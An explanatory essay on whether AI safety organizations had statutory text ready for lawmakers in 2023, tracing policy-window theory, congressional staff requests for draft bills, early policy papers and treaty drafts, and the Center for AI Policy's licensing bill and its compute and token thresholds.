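# Whether AI safety organizations had draft legislation ready in 2023

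## What ready legislation means, and why 2023 was the test

AI safety organizations are research institutes and advocacy groups that try to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. For years most of them worked on technical problems or wrote for other researchers. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels wanted to hear about those risks. An organization that wants a law can offer lawmakers an argument for it or statutory text, which is wording in the form of a law, with definitions, duties, a responsible agency and penalties. How much statutory text the safety organizations had in 2023 is documented, and it matters because some people in the field believe the organizations wasted their best opportunity.

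That complaint surfaced in mid-2023, while public attention was still rising. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) and why no "battle plans" were ready. The post dealt mostly with public persuasion, but it also listed policy advocates and political contacts among the missing preparations. Several commenters disagreed. One cited sympathetic press coverage and British government money for safety research. Others attributed the criticism to hindsight, or said that the field had been tiny and that any plan would have become outdated every couple of years. But one commenter, surprised by how suddenly things had changed, wished more "huge asks" had been ready in advance.

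Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, later made the charge more specific. In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that most of the research was too abstract to help much in politics. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, took nearly the opposite view. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht suggested that the policy window from 2022 onward was too small for the ambitions people brought to it, and that the early push for binding rules may mainly have organized the opposition. If Leicht is right, having finished bills ready in 2023 would have changed little and might have done harm.

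### Why proposals have to come before the attention

A standard political science source for the idea that advocates should prepare solutions in advance is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a conspicuous event. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window is a limited period when the three streams can come together and new law becomes more likely.

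On this account, the solution often exists first, and its backers look for a problem to attach it to. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as writing that such advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They need to have solutions ready because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note, attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, and most windows close before anyone has used them.

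In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He advised people like himself to develop alternatives and keep them alive until then. Opponents also cite the passage. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) presents it as a lesson to neoliberal disciples and refers readers to Naomi Klein, a critic of the method.

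Friedman wrote about ideas lying around, and Kingdon about proposals, which could be anything that specialists had debated and refined. Neither said that these had to be bills. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), which summarizes the theory, describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The theory therefore supports preparing in advance, but doesn't specify how close to a statute a proposal needs to be.

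Recent writers on AI give the same advice for the next window. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call for "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could deploy quickly after an AI disaster. They do not think a prepared text is enough on its own. In their case studies, which include the 2007–08 financial crisis, responses worked best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed. They also blame the present deadlock between states on conflicting interests, not a lack of foresight.

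### From an idea to a bill

"Having legislation ready" can mean several things, and people who argue about 2023 often mean different ones. The table shows the stages of a hypothetical proposal requiring government permission for very large AI training runs, from the first idea to a bill before Congress.

| Stage | What exists | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | A goal, with no mechanism | "Government should license the most powerful AI models." |
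| Specific white paper | A policy paper with numbers, a named agency, staff and cost | An office of 50 people in the Commerce Department reviews every training run above a stated size |
| Outline of a bill | A list of provisions, without operative wording | One line each on definitions, applications, inspections and fines |
| Full statutory text | Complete legal wording | "A developer may not begin a covered training run without a license under section 4." |
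| Text with a legislator behind it | The same wording, and a member willing to carry it | A senator's staff revise the draft and look for colleagues to join |
| Introduced bill | A numbered bill before a committee | The senator introduces it and becomes its sponsor |

Model legislation, or a model bill, is full statutory text that someone outside a legislature writes for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. The stages do not always come in order, because a proposal can have legislators behind it before it has statutory text. Senators, for example, can publish a framework, which is a short statement of what a future bill should contain. In California, a member can introduce an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do later but leaves the operative rules unwritten. An intent bill has a number and an official author (California's term for the member who introduces it), but it may contain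 less legal detail than a good white paper.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* lists advocacy groups among those who supply Congress with proposals and then press for action on them. A member may introduce a proposal unchanged or redraft it, according to *Sources of Legislation*, a guide on THOMAS, the former public website for congressional documents. Professional drafters usually work on it before it is introduced.

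Each chamber of Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys turn a member's policy into legal language. The Senate office dates from 1919, and the House office had about 50 attorneys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The attorneys work in confidence and don't take sides on a policy's merits. They also advise on drafts that other people have prepared. No House rule requires members to use them for a bill. Outside groups cannot go to the House office directly, and it refers people with ideas to their representative. Even with a willing representative there can be a wait, because the law puts individual members last in priority, behind committees and members who are managing a bill on the floor.

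The attorneys need a set of decisions from the client. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists them: whom the policy applies to and with what exceptions, whether an existing agency or a new one carries it out and which one, what happens to those who disobey and whether the penalties are civil or criminal, when the rule takes effect, and whether existing law must change to avoid a conflict. The attorneys can supply the numbering, cross-references, amendments to older statutes and house style, but the client has to choose the agency and the size of the fine.

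Three pages can be enough because the answers to those questions fit in that space, and a legislator who has them can get a proper bill written. A two-hundred-page report that weighs five possible agencies and recommends none doesn't give the drafter a policy to write into a bill. The same House guide warns that some problems have no legislative solution because nobody can state the policy specifically enough.

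The bank rescue of 2008 is the best-known case of a very short draft. On September 19, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the chairman of the Federal Reserve asked congressional leaders for new powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008) records that an unofficial three-page draft was circulating that weekend. It allowed the Treasury to buy up to $700 billion in mortgage-related assets. The negotiated bill ran to 110 pages in the version on Nancy Pelosi's website, according to a TIME writer who analyzed a copy from the House Financial Services Committee and concluded that Paulson had got what he wanted.

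Advocates for AI safety like this example, but they should use it carefully. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the AI policy writer gabsherm, uses it to argue for preparing proposals before a crisis and dates the Treasury's draft to months before the crash. The research service's report establishes only when the draft circulated. More important, the draft came from the Treasury, at the request of officials whom congressional leaders could hardly ignore, and they would have received three pages from a small nonprofit differently. Gabsherm concedes that this case and two others, on cybersecurity and on surveillance after September 11, all grew out of relationships inside government.

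Drafting can also be slow. The guide on THOMAS mentions drafts that followed a year or more of study by a commission or committee, including the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. A group that has only a general idea when the window opens may well finish its draft after the window closes.

### The window of 2023

The main dates run as follows.

- **November 30, 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
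- **May 16, 2023.** A Senate Judiciary subcommittee questions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM on the dangers of AI.
- **May 30, 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
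- **June 2023.** Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announces a push for AI legislation, as TIME (2023) recalled in its review of the year.
- **September to December 2023.** Schumer and three colleagues hold nine AI Insight Forums, meetings at which senators hear from outside experts.
- **October 30, 2023.** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **December 8, 2023.** Negotiators for the European Union's member states and parliament agree on the AI Act.

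Members of Congress wanted to regulate AI in 2023 but did not know what to enact. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023), published three days after the May hearing, reported Schumer saying that Congress had to move fast. It also quoted Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who thought guardrails were a good idea but then asked what that meant. "I don't know," Hawley said. "Nobody knows, right?" Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, acknowledged that Congress lacked the expertise. Suggestions at the hearing included a federal agency to write AI rules and a right for injured people to sue AI companies, both of which belong in the top row of the table.

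Yet in that same week three Democratic senators unveiled legislation that would require a disclaimer on federal campaign ads made with AI. The bill addressed a narrow and familiar harm, which made it easy to write. Rules for the most capable general-purpose systems were harder to draft, and a prepared outsider might have helped with them.

The forums still left legislation to be written on many points. More than 150 experts took part, and the program included one session on privacy and liability and another on safeguarding against AI risks. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group issued its roadmap afterwards, in May 2024, a year after the hearing. The four senators backed some existing bills by number, such as one to authorize a shared national research resource for AI, but on many other points they encouraged committees to develop legislation.

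The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so European advocates already had a bill moving through the official process, and lawmakers could add provisions to it. They needed amendments rather than the whole bills that American advocates needed.

It is harder to say when the window closed. In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen, a critic of the movement, wrote in *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* that its influence may have waned. But California's legislature was still working on a major AI safety bill, SB 1047, which was defeated that September. Draft text that arrived early in 2024 therefore came after the Senate's interest had peaked but in time for California's legislature.

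### Licensing, compute thresholds and strict liability

Most of the proposals discussed here for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) use at least one of three legal devices.

Licensing means that a developer must have government permission before training, holding or releasing certain models. Under American drug law, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Licensing appeals to people who fear irreversible accidents because it lets the state stop a project before any harm occurs. It is also the hardest of the three to draft, because drafters must create or choose a licensing office, specify what an applicant must show, and provide for appeals and for developers who go ahead without permission.

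A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. Lawmakers who want to reach only the largest models need some way to pick them out, and a developer can calculate computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. For a dense language model, one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

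training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimate is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, the general threshold in the US executive order. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the estimate counts only that fraction. A statute that relies on such a number must also specify whether later rounds of training add to the total.

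Strict liability makes a defendant responsible for harm without proof of carelessness. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what reasonable care in building an AI system is. Strict liability removes that requirement, as American courts have long done for activities such as blasting with explosives. The injured person still has to prove the harm and its cause. Because courts apply the rule after harm occurs, a legislature can enact it without setting up an agency, and the text can be short. But it must specify which harms count and whether the developer, the company that deploys the model or the user has to pay.

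## What congressional staff asked for in mid-2023 and what safety groups could offer

Akash Wasil had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He described them later that year in Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation with another LessWrong user. Since March he had worked on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, which included helping it respond to a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. For that response, he had to consider where in government a licensing office should sit and what information it should review, and he wondered what policymakers would think of his ideas.

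Wasil got meetings easily by sending a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy, saying where he worked and that he was preparing a comment for NTIA. The number of replies impressed him, and he doubted that he could have had so many meetings on another subject. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. Many were grateful to find someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies work on frontier models. Before going, he had consulted 10 to 20 AI governance specialists. The vast majority of those he asked had never spoken to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent specialist told him not to go.

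At first he only talked through some ideas from the NTIA comment, and about halfway through he began carrying a printed one-page summary. The comment grew to more than 20 pages, which he later thought was far too long. "Lots of people asked me if I had draft legislation," he recalled. They wanted to see the licensing system written as a short bill, and he didn't have one, though he later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy. He said that if he were doing it again, he would bring draft legislation, because people seem to take visitors who have it more seriously.

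### How far one account goes

Wasil's recollection is good evidence that staff asked for bill text, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done with it. He didn't count how many asked. His email reached everyone on a list, but he met only those who chose to answer, and he brought up licensing himself, which invited the request. He also warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him that he had wasted their time. Staff may ask for a draft to find out whether a visitor is serious. By the time he told the story, he was recommending the Center for AI Policy to donors, and he disclosed that its founder, Thomas Larsen, was a friend.

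Judging by Wasil's figures, few offices would have wanted a finished bill. About 10% of offices told him they were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's, which comes to between five and seven offices if every meeting was with a different one. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help move legislation. A bill needs only one sponsor to be introduced, so a ready draft might well have found one, but passing it would have been harder. Wasil was struck by how many points there are at which a bill can fail, particularly with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House.

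A reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 objected that the account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader thought that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet, and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, because a chair can often keep a bill from getting out of committee. The reader supported Wasil's point that staff want drafts, and said they get annoyed when people bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to find the solution. According to the reader, staff want the finished text, which they will then rewrite or throw away.

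Other evidence also suggests that congressional staff were interested. Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were still drafting a model bill when they gave the interview *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. As Congress left for its August recess, 28 staffers attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford, according to *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin. They included aides to Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Senator Rick Scott, a Republican.

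Staff who wanted draft wording could also get it from industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) quoted Swanson, an advocate who had worked on behalf of the California Consumer Privacy Act. She said that technology interests had asked to change just seven words of that long and complex law, and that the change would have defeated its purpose. An advocate who brings only principles to a meeting can't easily spot or answer an edit like that.

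### What was on paper

Two policy documents were already public when Wasil arrived in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) appeared on April 12, three weeks after the institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. It recommended that governments require outside audits and certification of powerful systems, regulate access to computing power, set up national AI agencies, and establish liability for harm. It also recommended that they require watermarks to help trace leaked models, fund more safety research, and develop standards for identifying AI-generated content.

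The institute's liability proposal was fairly detailed. It would have made developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable for harm. Developers and the companies deploying their systems would have been jointly liable wherever the developer had authorized the deployment, so an injured person could collect the full amount from either. A drafter could have started from this, because it specified who would pay and under what standard. But the institute wanted the rule to cover harm to "communities, and society" as well as to individuals and property, and it didn't explain who would sue on society's behalf.

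The recommendation on computing power was further from a statute. It would make access to "large amounts" of specialized computing depend on completing a risk assessment. The institute didn't define a large amount or say who would judge the assessment, so, read literally, the proposal would let a developer proceed even if the assessment found serious risks. The institute adopted a blueprint for the national agency that the economist Anton Korinek had published at Brookings in December 2021, which let the agency choose the threshold for its own oversight. The brief as a whole falls between a general idea and a specific white paper, and its liability proposal is the closest to an outline of a bill.

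Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) five days later. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and sat on Anthropic's board, but he presented the ideas as his own. People had been asking him for policy ideas since the recent advances in AI. Two of the twelve would require licenses, one to assemble large clusters of advanced chips and the other to develop frontier models. Others included mandatory incident reports, an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, and a power cutoff for large data centers. The closest he came to setting a threshold was an example under export controls, where he suggested covering models trained with as much computation as a billion dollars could buy at the time.

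The entry on licensing frontier models is three sentences long, so it counts as a general idea. Muehlhauser wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for immediate implementation, and that his post didn't give readers enough to know exactly what to advocate. He added, however, that experts had begun to draft possible details for most of them. Some unpublished work was therefore under way in April 2023, and published documents may make the field look a little less prepared than it was.

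The fullest of the proposals, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), came out in July, too late for Wasil's meetings. It had 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gives three reasons why frontier models need their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly to people who will ignore the safeguards.

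Their scheme had three building blocks:

1. **Standards.** A process involving many parties would write safety standards for developers and update them quickly as the technology changed.
2. **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to regulators, and whistleblowers would have protection, so that the government knew what companies were building.
3. **Compliance.** A supervisory authority could identify and punish violations, or the government could license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development too.

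For the first building block, the paper proposed an initial set of standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before deployment, including whether it had dangerous capabilities and how controllable it was, and outside experts would also examine it. The results would determine whether the developer could deploy the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. The developer would repeat the assessment if significant new information about the model's capabilities emerged. The paper said stricter practices might follow, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models.

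"Frontier AI Regulation" is a serious piece of policy design, and a legislator could have learned a great deal from it, but it was not enough to write a bill from. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It acknowledged that this definition was not precise enough for regulation, and said that determining exactly what the rules should cover was not its authors' role. It described options for compliance without committing to one. Attorneys in the legislative counsel's office would have sent a client back to settle questions about coverage and compliance.

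| Decision | What a drafter still needed to know |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether a number of operations, a test of capabilities or both bring a model under the law, and who is exempt |
| Agency | Whether the Commerce Department, another existing body or a new one is in charge, and with what staff and money |
| Timing | Whether a developer needs permission before training, before release or both |
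| License | What an applicant must prove, how long the agency has to answer, and when it can revoke a license |
| Penalty | Whether violations are civil or criminal, how large the fines are, and what happens to a model trained without permission |
| Appeal | Who hears a developer whom the agency has refused, and whether work may continue in the meantime |

It isn't obvious that the paper should have filled in that table. Several of its authors worked for companies that the law would regulate, and readers might reasonably have distrusted a definition those companies had helped write. A group of 24 people from rival institutions can also agree on building blocks more easily than on the size of a fine, and a note on the first page says that not every author endorsed every claim by being listed. But the staffers who asked Wasil for a draft were in effect asking whether anyone had made these choices.

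By autumn, safety groups were at least sending their requests to the right people. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, went to Schumer and seven other members of Congress on October 25, a day after Schumer's second forum. It called for three concrete federal policies.

### Why so little was concrete

Commenters on Akash and hath's post argued about this. One was astonished that most governance specialists had never talked to congressional staff, and asked bluntly what these specialists did. The reply was that many did research. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many had believed that anyone who raised extinction with policymakers would look crazy. Those who did approach government had focused on the executive branch, which moves faster than Congress but often needs Congress to create anything as large as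 a new agency or a licensing system.

Another commenter defended the researchers by citing work such as a paper on verifying rules about large training runs by monitoring computation. A skeptic replied that these were decent projects, but that governance was supposed to be short of execution, not research. The defender disagreed, saying that until recently governance people had had "very few policy asks for government". The defender knew a safety advocate who had been on a good track toward influence in government but quit to do research because the field had little to ask of the federal government. If that is right, the field lacked more than legal drafting, because many people in it had not yet decided what they wanted.

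The commenters disagreed about what had changed by 2023. One possibility was that the research had finally produced results. Muehlhauser's post gives this some support. He recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, and he now had twelve to suggest. The other possibility was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had prompted officials to ask for suggestions, and specialists had responded by publishing ideas they already had. A commenter who took this view said that the public proposals were hardly any closer to the text of a bill, an executive order, an amendment or a treaty.

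The second explanation fits the April documents better. The Future of Life Institute took the idea for its agency from Korinek's 2021 article. It also referred readers to a detailed proposal for monitoring computation, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and several Anthropic employees had submitted to a UK government review in August 2022. Both proposals predate ChatGPT, so the field was not quite as short of policy ideas then as the commenters remembered. The researchers' defender had invited others to name good policy requests from before 2022, and Korinek's blueprint is one.

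### The treaty drafts

Some people who worried about AI did write legal text in 2023, but mostly treaties. On April 28, the Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian association, announced a contest for law and philosophy students in *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023). Entrants were to draft an international agreement based on an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, which called for shutting down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful systems. The entries were online by about early August. The Campaign waived copyright when it announced the winners, so any government could have used the drafts, but they were student work and no government had asked for them.

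A more developed design, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also dates from 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) attributes it to Tolga Bilge and says it set two compute thresholds. Only an international body, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These numbers and the named institution make the design at least as developed as a specific white paper. An open letter that circulated in October, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, was less specific. It listed four components, including compute thresholds that would fall over time and a commission to monitor compliance, but contained no treaty articles.

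The clearest case of full legal text came in November, when Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The paper contains a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, with definitions, numbered obligations, and clauses on ratification and withdrawal. Miotti credited Bilge's treaty and the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons as models, and remarked that despite widespread interest there had been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". Wasil had also worked on the draft, and he asked for help strengthening it when he posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum.

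Miotti's treaty also has two thresholds. It would require countries to regulate the development and use of systems above 10²¹ FLOP, and to prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 took 7,000% more computation than GPT-3, which is about 71 times as much, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

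| Training computation (FLOP) | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation begins under Miotti's treaty |
| 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may build larger models under Bilge's treaty |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3, released in 2020 |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition begins under Miotti's treaty |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, released in March 2023 (estimate) |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Prohibition begins under Bilge's treaty |

Bilge's upper limit would have stopped development a little above GPT-4, while Miotti's would have outlawed GPT-4 itself, which the public had been using for eight months. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared, the threshold at which rules would first apply ranged from 10²¹ in Miotti's to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Safety advocates who had chosen a number disagreed, so a staffer who asked the field for its threshold would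 have had several answers.

Miotti's text shows some signs of haste. One article refers to a "FLIP threshold". More seriously, the treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers in 2023 did most of the arithmetic for large models with 16-bit numbers, so a company's lawyers could have argued that most of a training run didn't count. Such mistakes are easy to fix, and finding them is one reason to circulate a draft early.

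A treaty, however well drafted, would not have given Wasil's contacts what they wanted. A member of Congress cannot introduce one as a bill, because under the Constitution the president makes treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must consent. Miotti's treaty would also have been of limited use in drafting an American licensing law. Under its second article, each country "undertakes to regulate" systems between the two thresholds, with audits and security requirements as examples. National legislation would still have had to choose an agency and set penalties and an appeals process. The treaty even left its own international enforcement agency to later negotiations. It needed only two ratifications to take effect.

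Governments were meanwhile writing a treaty. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated July 7, was the basis for negotiations on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was a legislative vehicle, like the AI Act in Brussels, but it doesn't count as preparation by safety groups because an official committee produced it. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) offered governments a "Declaration on AI Safety" to consider at their November meeting in Bletchley Park. A declaration is quicker to agree on than a convention because it is normally not binding.

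The preference for treaties continued after 2023. When members of both houses of Congress later asked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, for specific legislative proposals, it replied with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's staff explained that they were not policy experts and had much more to say about ambitious measures than about legislation that would be easier to pass.

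## The Center for AI Policy's bill, from August 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy set out to write the kind of draft that congressional staff had asked Wasil for. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Thomas Larsen, who led it, had been a technical AI safety researcher. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, became legislative director and took charge of the bill. On August 28, Larsen (2023) wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* that many organizations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. He said his group would turn ideas into "concrete legislative text" and argue for it during the current policy window.

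In the same announcement Larsen wrote, "We have proposed legislation to establish a federal authority". The authority would monitor AI hardware and license advanced systems. In a clear emergency it could also shut down frontier development, a power Larsen called a "stop button". Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harm. If Larsen was referring to a complete bill, one safety organization had federal licensing legislation ready just before Schumer's forums began.

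### What the group had written by the end of 2023

"We have proposed legislation" could mean that the group had written a bill or that it had suggested Congress write one. For more detail, Larsen referred readers to a page on the group's website called "Responsible AI Act," which was probably an outline. One reader who liked it was surprised by how short and direct it was. Another asked where the safety standards it mentioned would come from and how anyone would enforce them. A full statute would have answered both questions, or at least named an official responsible for answering them.

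Seven weeks later the group was still describing its ideas in general terms. In a comment of October 18 to the National AI Advisory Committee, Larsen (2023) recommended a registry of advanced chips, recording their location, owner, use and cluster size, and a federal office to license frontier models before development or deployment. He didn't say which department should house the office, what an applicant would have to prove or what the fines would be. Green-Lowe and Kraus were still drafting when they gave the undated interview *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, and Green-Lowe later dated the bill's first published edition to April 2024.

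Some private text probably existed by the autumn, because a fundraising notice from that period described plans to hire researchers and lawyers to improve the group's "legislative text". Larsen also defended the group's numerical thresholds by arguing that a law needs a concrete definition. In 2023 the group most likely had a public outline and an unfinished private draft.

It is unclear whether anyone in Congress read that draft. Neither the August announcement nor the October comment names an office that had seen legal wording, but this proves little, because Green-Lowe later refused to identify offices that had accepted the group's edits to their own bills, on the grounds that naming them would break Washington's norms. The group was also new to formal lobbying. Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) reported that it registered its first lobbyists in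 late 2023 and spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying from October to December.

### A definition that caught too much

Under the group's first definition of a frontier model, a model would have come under the licensing authority if it met any one of several tests. These included scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, and training on 1 trillion tokens. There were also tests for the number of parameters and the cost of training, but their exact figures are uncertain. A critic discussed a threshold of 80 billion parameters, while Larsen's reply mentioned 70 billion. In the same exchange, a critic suggested $10 million as a reasonable cost threshold, which may or may not have been the group's own figure.

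Larsen chose 70% because the best openly available model at the time, Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.9%. Anyone who wanted a model that weak could already download Llama 2, so he saw little point in regulating models below the threshold. He thought someone might plausibly build a model above it into something dangerous. He also said that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, and that the government needed authority over models well before they could.

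Under the token test, the definition still covered Llama 2, the model that the exam score was meant to exclude, because Meta had trained it on 2 trillion tokens. One critic listed seven families of open models over the threshold and said the proposal would affect nearly every language model from the previous six months. Another searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found 3,276 results, and understood the proposal to require government review of every one. The group had been telling people that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

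Larsen answered that the government would refuse far fewer models than the definition allowed it to refuse, and that clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption. But within weeks he dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and said the group planned to move to tiers, with the lower ones requiring reports but no license. He also rewrote the claim about who would be affected to name a few large laboratories "and people working with their models". A critic pointed out that this meant many thousands of people, since developers had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 files more than 500,000 times.

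The critic also raised an objection that Larsen's appeal to official discretion did not answer, and that holds even for someone who cares only about AI takeover. An agency with authority over thousands of harmless models would receive thousands of applications. It could study each one and become so hated that Congress abolished it, or it could approve them all without reviewing them. The critic thought it might do both, and cited the Food and Drug Administration as a precedent.

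Others disagreed about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. One commenter wanted it to fall by half each year, reasoning that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every year. If a model built with the methods of 2023 becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, then after ten years about a thousandth as much, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be enough. The same commenter thought the group should admit that its rules would reach most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Another critic wanted the threshold set at a percentage of the best model's performance, so that it would rise as the best model improved. A falling threshold makes sense if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because ordinary developers will eventually reach that level, whereas a rising one makes sense if the main worry is systems unlike any that people have already used.

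### From tokens to computation

For the lowest dividing line in its 2024 bill, the group used computation. The usual formula for dense models gives Llama 2's largest version

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is 16% below the new line of 10²⁴. The table applies both rules to four models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Token rule of 2023 | Compute line of 2024 |
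|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Not caught | Below |
| Llama 2, small | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Caught | Below |
| Llama 2, large | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Caught | Below |
| Llama 3, large | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Caught | Above |

A token count ignores the size of the model. The token test covered the small Llama 2, which a hobbyist could run at home, but not GPT-3, which took more than three times as much computation to train (though the parameter test would have covered GPT-3). The compute threshold sorted the models more sensibly, but it was already low when the group announced it. Meta released Llama 3 nine days later, and training its 70-billion-parameter version took about six times the threshold.

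The bill counted the computation used in a model's "final training run", which usually means the full-scale run, not the experiments before it. But a literal reading would let a developer who trained a model in several stages count only the last one, and a company near the bill's computation threshold would have had a reason to try this.

### The text of 2024

The Center for AI Policy had posted its model legislation on its website by March 11, 2024, almost ten months after the Senate hearing with Altman and three months after the last of Schumer's forums. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the center linked the bill to one part of the Action Plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had written a 284-page report for the State Department. The center invited congressional offices to use all or part of the bill and offered to help adapt it. It formally announced the bill on April 9 in *Release*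 (2024), with a one-page summary and an explanation of each section. Politico Pro noted that the bill had no congressional sponsors, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post that quoted its coverage.

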